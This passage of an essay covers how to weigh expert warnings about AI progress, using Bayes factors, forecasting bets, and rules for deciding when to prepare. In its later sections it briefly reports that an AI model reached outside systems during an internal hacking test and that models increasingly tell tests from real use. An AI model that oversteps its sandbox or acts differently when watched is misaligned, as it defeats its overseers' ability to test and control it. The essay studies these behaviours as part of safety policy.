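His longer record fits under-correction better. In 2021 he gave roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and his median was 2060. He then moved his median to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. By the end of 2024 he must have given AGI by 2036 more than a 50% chance. In 2021 he should have thought such a fivefold rise at most 20% likely, allowing for some change in definitions. One probable reason for the rise is that in 2021, as AI Futures Project records, he was deliberately discounting early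 dates because he thought that people who work on AI lean towards them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes Carlsmith's complaint about all the November revisions, which he says "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". The companies had been describing their acceleration for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. The criticism is fair to anyone who thought such a report likely but waited for it before updating. It is less fair to the AI Futures Project, which had given the result a low probability, though arguably that probability should have been higher. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. He has read the same report and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

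### Two forecasts of Olympiad gold

A revision is easier to judge if the forecaster says in advance how each result would change her mind. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the dangers of advanced AI, had argued for years about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden jump. They looked for a disagreement that would be resolved sooner, and in November 2021 they settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

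Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, calculated how strongly each outcome would support one forecaster over the other. If AI won gold, the Bayes factor in Yudkowsky's favour would be 16/8 = 2, which is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If it didn't, the factor in Christiano's favour would be 92/84 ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit. A win for Yudkowsky would be much stronger evidence because it was much less likely.

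Christiano also wrote down how an AI winning gold would change two of his other beliefs. He didn't say what he would believe if AI failed to win, but those figures follow from conservation of expected evidence.

| Christiano's belief | In 2022 | If AI wins gold | If it doesn't (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| A sudden "hard takeoff" | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

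He added that losing would be general evidence that "my error bars are too narrow", which would be a reason to widen his other forecasts as well as move them.

AI reached gold-medal level in a mathematics contest in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the forecasting question had resolved as yes. By his own reckoning, this should have doubled the odds he gave to transformative AI by 2040. The result was still a small win for Yudkowsky. One reader objected that even a factor of 2 was "far too strong", because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. Each forecast rested on a few hours' thought, and Christiano had never worked on programs that prove theorems. He had also said beforehand that the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving.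 Afterwards, another reader admitted to having lost track of which views of the world had led the two men to disagree.

The one flaw in Christiano's plan was that it ignored evidence arriving before the official result. He said that a silver medal wouldn't lead him to make any of these changes. AI reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, which must have made gold in 2025 much more likely. If it raised the chance of gold from 8% to 50%, and affected his forecast only in that way, his probability for transformative AI by 2040 should have risen immediately to about 32%, halfway between his forecasts with and without a gold medal.

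### Counting witnesses

Most listeners hear that an expert is shocked and have to decide what that adds, rather than comparing models of their own. If they already know about the event, such as Olympiad gold, they can use its Bayes factor directly. They can then infer from the expert's shock that her model gave the event a low probability and that her other forecasts from the same model may be off too.

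Ten experts shocked by the same result should therefore not be counted as ten separate observations. If gold in one contest doubles the odds of fast progress, a listener who counted each expert's shock as another doubling would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The experts may also share the assumption that failed, because they have read the same papers and taught each other's students. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project and many others revised their dates after reading the same METR report, so their revisions are several interpretations of one piece of evidence.

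The experts who weren't surprised also count, and they often matter more. Suppose 60 of 100 experts gave an event a 10% chance and expect AGI around 2050, while the other 40 gave it a 50% chance and expect AGI around 2035. If the event happens, the first group's weight becomes 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the second's becomes 40 × 0.5 = 20. The second group's share of the total weight rises from 40% to 77%, and the average date moves from 2044 to about 2038.

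The forecast doesn't move earlier than 2035, because nobody in either group expects AGI before then. The surprise of the 60 is a reason to listen to the 40, but moving the forecast earlier than theirs would take evidence that they were also expecting progress to be too slow. The 40 may be people who expect everything soon and were bound to be right eventually. Their failed forecasts of early arrivals would show this, so the calculation has to include those.

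Christiano thought that most people who worked in deep learning would have given gold a probability of more than 16%. One reader gave 30%, a better forecast than Yudkowsky's by a factor of almost 2, but when someone asked how he had reached it, he called it "just an intuition". He earned credit for the forecast, but it came with no model that others could apply to the next question.

Testimony from inside AI companies has a different weakness, because some employees will predict rapid progress whatever is happening. Kokotajlo and colleagues still give it a little weight. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least slight evidence in favour. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some insiders making this prediction is 95% if coding will be automated by then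 and 80% if it won't. Hearing the prediction then multiplies the odds of automation by only 95/80 ≈ 1.2. If no insider had made it, the odds would have been multiplied by 5/20, or a quarter.

### Evidence about pace and evidence about harm

All the Bayes factors so far concern how fast AI is improving. Experts who give warnings usually also predict that the outcome will be bad. To test that prediction, we need an observation that is more likely if advanced AI turns out to be harmful than if it doesn't. A 1.7-fold speed-up in research, or a gold medal, is about equally likely either way, so its Bayes factor for harm is close to 1.

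Pace can still affect the total risk, but only within limits. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. This implies that the chance of catastrophe if such AI existed was 5/65, or about 8%. If new evidence about pace had made him certain that it would exist, his total would have risen only to about 8%. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, so most of the increase must have come from a higher chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. He explains that he had imagined facing machines that outstrip people in science, strategy and persuasion, and realized that he would be more than 8% scared.

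Faster progress may raise that other number too, if it leaves less time for safety work. Lifland and colleagues argue this when they say companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. They may be right, but showing it would take evidence about the safety work, which METR's figure for the speed-up doesn't provide. Forecasting skill doesn't settle the matter either, because accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had no clear link with views about extinction.

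The absence of harm so far is also weak evidence against future harm. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers whether sending Ukraine new kinds of weapon could provoke Russia to use a nuclear one. It compares a theory that each new kind has a 2% chance of doing so with a theory that none has any chance. If both theories start at 50%, three deliveries without a nuclear attack lower the first theory's probability only to 48.5%, because even under that theory the chance of no attack was about 94% (0.98³). The same applies to a theory that each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Fifty generations without one would lower that theory's probability only from 50% to 27%.

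## Deciding how much to prepare when the date is unknown

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to believe a warning, but her response should also depend on the resources preparing would take and how much harm it would prevent. She may therefore have good reason to change her plans on weak evidence or keep them despite strong evidence.

### A rule for when to prepare

The simplest rule is to prepare if

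probability of early arrival × loss averted > cost of preparing

"Early" means before the preparation would be ready if people waited to start it. The loss averted is the damage that the preparation would prevent. If an event would do 100 units of damage and the preparation would prevent a fifth of it, the loss averted is 20 units.

Suppose preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if the technology arrives early. Preparing is then worthwhile when the probability of early arrival is above 5%. A warning that raises this probability from 3% to 8% raises the expected benefit from 0.6 to 1.6, which makes preparing worthwhile. If the warning instead raises it from 30% to 40%, the expected benefit rises from 6 to 8, but the decision stays the same because preparing was already worth the cost.

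A Bayes factor of only 1.5 is enough to raise a probability from 4% to 6%, which reverses this decision. Raising it from 30% to 80% takes a factor of more than 9 and leaves the decision unchanged. Two forecasters who disagree about whether the right figure is 30% or 80% should therefore be making the same preparation today.

They may still disagree about other preparations, because each has its own threshold:

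| Cost, if the loss averted is 20 | Threshold | Warning moves 3% to 8% | Warning moves 30% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | Prepare either way | Prepare either way |
| 1 | 5% | Decision reverses | Prepare either way |
| 7 | 35% | Don't prepare either way | Decision reverses |
| 12 | 60% | Don't prepare either way | Don't prepare either way |

Surprise at the pace of AI is mainly evidence about the probability of early arrival. If early arrival would do damage only one time in four, the expected benefit of preparing falls to a quarter, and the probability of early arrival needed to justify it rises from 5% to 20%. For a listener who puts that probability at 8%, this preparation isn't worthwhile, however fast AI is moving, unless she also has evidence that harm is more likely.

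In practice, people usually choose between starting to prepare this year and starting next year. Suppose a preparation takes three years. If work starts in January 2027, it is ready in January 2030. If work starts a year later, it is ready in January 2031, so the delay matters only if the event comes during 2030. Suppose also that the preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20. With a 4% chance that the event comes in 2030, waiting adds an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. With a 30% chance of learning within the year that the preparation isn't needed, waiting saves an expected 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, plus a little interest. Starting now is better, although the event will probably not come in 2030.

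### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for a signal

Many people would rather wait until AGI is clearly near. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no such moment will come. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who says it is too early to work on the dangers of AGI is relying on some later sign that the time has come.
2. Long notice is no excuse for idleness anyway. If astronomers saw an alien ship 30 years away, people would start planning at once, or at least draw up a schedule of what to begin when.
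3. A breakthrough can look decades away until shortly before it happens, even to the people who make it, as flight did to Wilbur Wright.
4. The best-informed team determines the date. Everyone else judges from what they know themselves, so the goal looks further off to them than it is.
5. Experts judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky guessed that one student could do in a week almost anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.
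6. Few experts who call AGI distant have a model of progress. He once asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, hesitantly.
7. People will dispute every sign. The first impressive feats that machines manage tend to be the ones that were easier than anyone thought, so a doubter can always say that the task was easy, as many did about chess.

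Yudkowsky adds that some leading researchers have described what would convince them. They would have to see how to build AGI with their current tools, stop finding their work difficult, or be very impressed by a machine's intelligence. He thinks these things will happen only when AGI is very close or has arrived.

He uses a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to explain why disputed signs don't prompt people to act. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one member of a group would have done so 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

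Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish. An alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else does, so nobody loses face by leaving. For people who feel too uncertain about AGI to act, he suggests imagining that everyone on Earth gave it the same 50% chance within some number of years and agreed on what to do at that point. If acting feels much easier in that case, uncertainty about the date wasn't what held them back.

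Some of these steps are weaker than others. The third relies on famous cases, which don't show how often insiders go wrong, and the sixth relies on a story about one panel. Grace (2021) also points out that Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards an alternative to the social explanation, in which people take the calm of others as evidence that there is no danger. If that is right, people need better information, such as published forecasts, rather than the permission to act that people who fear ridicule need.

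### Alarm after 2022

The claim that people will dispute every sign of imminent AGI has held up well so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, creating art and passing the Turing test among the signs people once proposed, and machines achieved them without producing agreement. The same explainer gives Olympiad gold as its example of a possible alarm. AI reached that level in 2025, and even readers of Christiano's bet disputed how much it showed. In November 2026, forecasters inferred different dates from the same METR report.

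Yudkowsky's prediction about public fear has done worse. He expected that any general panic would come from terrible reasoning, have nothing to do with real timelines, start with a Hollywood film and focus on fairly trivial dangers. But Hinton and Hofstadter raised the alarm in 2023 because of what language models could do, and the danger they described was that machines would surpass us. Officials took up the same concern. *The Problem*, in which Yudkowsky's own institute states its case, records that US senators held a forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and that a report commissioned by the State Department warned of a possible "extinction-level threat". We don't yet know whether the alarm was well timed, because AGI hasn't arrived by any agreed definition.

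Grace had objected to the idea of paralysis before any of this happened. She doubts that people escape danger by waiting for alarms, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the participant who sat among actors still stayed put. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths restaurant in 1979, possibly because they didn't want to leave before paying, though Grace isn't sure that explanation is well supported. She thinks concern grows as evidence accumulates, people make arguments, and a few risk embarrassment early. In her view, embarrassment makes concern grow more slowly than it should but doesn't prevent it from growing.

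The years since 2022 look more like Grace's account, with a forum, a summit, company policies and then some laws, but no single moment when everyone agreed. This doesn't show that the response was fast enough. *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development, which they haven't done. But even if every step of Yudkowsky's argument is right, it shows only that waiting for certainty is a bad plan. Deciding how much to spend still requires the costs and losses in the preparation rule.

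### What false alarms cost

People who follow the rule will prepare for many things that don't happen. If they act whenever the probability is 8%, they should expect between 11 and 12 false alarms for each real event, and still come out ahead if they have estimated the costs correctly. A run of false alarms therefore isn't proof of bad judgement.

The calculation changes if false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Suppose each false alarm also does harm *k* by reducing trust. Acting at 8% is then worthwhile only if 1.6 > 1 + 0.92*k*, or *k* < 0.65. If *k* is larger, people should wait to warn until the probability is higher.

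Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on the size of this effect, because forecasters issue many of them and most are false. In 2008, 75% of American warnings were not followed by a confirmed tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the country with different shares of false alarms, controlling for such things as the storm's strength and the time of day. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people than expected and injured 14 to 32% more.

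These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter had data on deaths and injuries, not on whether people had ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to predict or escape.

Later researchers surveyed people directly, with mixed results. One survey found that a county's real false-alarm rate didn't predict residents' estimates of the rate, but did predict how they responded to warnings. This is hard to explain if people respond less because they have noticed the false alarms. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no sign of the effect. Neither the county's false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely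 to protect themselves.

Surveys have the opposite weakness to casualty figures, since people may not do in a real storm what they report in a survey. The evidence is good enough to show that false alarms don't destroy trust in warnings altogether, but not to show whether they do any harm. Warnings clearly help overall. After new radar raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to 60%, expected deaths per tornado were 45% lower.

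Simmons and Sutter found in earlier work that more notice of a tornado isn't always better. Warnings 10 to 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths the most, while tornadoes with much longer notice killed more people than tornadoes with none. One possible reason is that people decide the warning was a false alarm when nothing happens quickly.

Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and the people who hear it have usually heard others. A warning about AI may remain in effect for decades, and if it has no date, it can never become a false alarm. Acting on it can also require far greater sacrifices than going to the basement, as following Hinton's advice about radiologists would have.

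### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice with less control over the timing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

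Part of the delay is scientific, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do, and its behaviour in tests before release often differs from its behaviour in use. Secrecy adds to the delay, since companies don't publish everything they know about their models. Legislation then takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

The report itself illustrates the problem. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it covers evidence published before December 2025. According to the report, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, three months after publication, METR had measured a model with an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person just over three hours. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already explained, in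 *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, why the previous edition needed an update before its year was out.

Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy. Under the preparation rule, a partial solution is to sort measures by how hard they are to undo. A reporting requirement that a legislature can repeal does little harm if it proves useless, so even a small probability of needing it justifies it. A ban or a new agency is harder to reverse, so the chance of entrenching a mistake should count against it.

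### Measures that wait for a test result

One can also agree beforehand on a response to a particular test result, without trying to guess the date. Bengio and colleagues describe such "if-then commitments", which many AI companies have adopted. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger security and restricts access.

Waiting for a test to detect the capability is attractive because nobody pays for most of the preparation unless the capability appears. Consider the preparation that costs 1 and averts a loss of 20. If regular testing costs 0.1, catches the danger in time in 80% of cases and gives no false alarms, then with a probability *p* of early arrival, preparing now gains 20*p* − 1 on average, and waiting for the test gains 0.8 × (20 − 1)*p* − 0.1.

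| Probability of early arrival | Gain from preparing now | Gain from waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Here the listener at 3% and the listener at 8%, who disagreed about preparing now, should both choose the test. Preparing at once is better only above about 19%. If the test catches the danger in time in only 40% of cases, that threshold falls to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

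The response also has to be ready before the danger arrives. If a safeguard takes eight months to build and the relevant ability doubles every four, the ability will double twice during that time, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the pace then quickens to a doubling every two months, the same trigger gives only four months' notice, half of what the safeguard needs. Trigger-based measures can be planned without a date, but they still depend on a guess about speed, and surprises about AI have often concerned speed. Preparations that take many years, such as training specialists, can't wait for a trigger.

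Safeguards against biological weapons show how a trigger can work when the evidence is unclear. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards to their new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Acting on a risk that can't be ruled out makes false alarms more likely and misses less likely, which makes sense when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

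In 2026, an OpenAI model became capable enough at hacking to trigger stricter safeguard requirements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it was, making Astra the first model the company had rated Critical. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

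eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also expected extra monitoring to add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Few companies would accept such a pause and the extra computing because of a forecast alone. But the test result wasn't the only cause, since a model had also reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI also conceded that its framework, largely written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Anyone who writes a trigger has to predict which abilities will matter, and that prediction can also be wrong.

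The larger weakness is that the company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what follows. Its leaders can reject safeguards their own advisers recommend. The commitment is also weakest in a race, when people would most want it to hold, because OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

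Laws have begun to add some outside pressure. California requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and the European Union's code of practice covers risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published an account of how its practices fit both. Outsiders can now check more of a company's promises against its actions, although Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge whether such rules reduce risk.

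Grace suggests that a fire alarm may help people because it doesn't depend on their own judgement, so they can defend leaving the building if anyone laughs. A published threshold can give the same defence to a manager who wants to stop a training run. People can build modest alarms of this kind for particular dangers, even though there may be no natural fire alarm for AGI.

### When "we may be surprised" justifies anything

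Under the preparation rule, almost any precaution seems worth taking if the possible loss is large enough. With a loss of 20 million and a cost of 1, the threshold probability is one in 20 million, and it is hard to be that sure AI won't surprise us.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that the book contains less evidence than readers would expect. They founded Mechanize to automate work, so they have a stake in this debate, but their complaint is still fair against any warning that rests only on the possibility of surprise.

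The possibility of being surprised supports opposite policies equally well. AI may become dangerous sooner than we expect, which favours slowing it down, but we may also be surprised by a plague that faster AI could have helped to cure, which favours speeding it up. Someone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss on one side has to do the same on the other, and without further information the two products can't be compared. No one can afford every precaution, so people have to rank preparations by expected loss averted per unit of cost. If a warning gives no way to estimate either, the preparations it calls for can't be ranked.

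To escape the objection, a warning has to supply four things:

- **A stated outcome.** Without one, nobody can estimate the loss or choose a preparation. Hofstadter's claim that humanity will be unprepared fails here, because he didn't say what it should prepare.
- **A date range, with a probability.** A wide range is fine. "Some day" isn't, because the rule needs the chance of arrival before the preparation is ready.
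- **A mechanism.** This is what makes one outcome likelier than its opposite, and it also shows whether the preparation would interrupt the harm.
- **A result that would count against it.** The result should concern the mechanism, since a few quiet years are weak evidence against a rare disaster.

Suppose a security researcher warns of a 30% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down several hospitals at once by the end of 2028, because AI models find flaws in old hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them. She says she will lower her estimate to 5% if, by the end of 2027, hospitals are repairing most such flaws within a week. A hospital can use her warning to decide whether to buy offline copies of its records. If the copies cost a twentieth of the loss they would avert, it should buy them now. At the end of 2027, it can check the repair times before paying for anything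 more.
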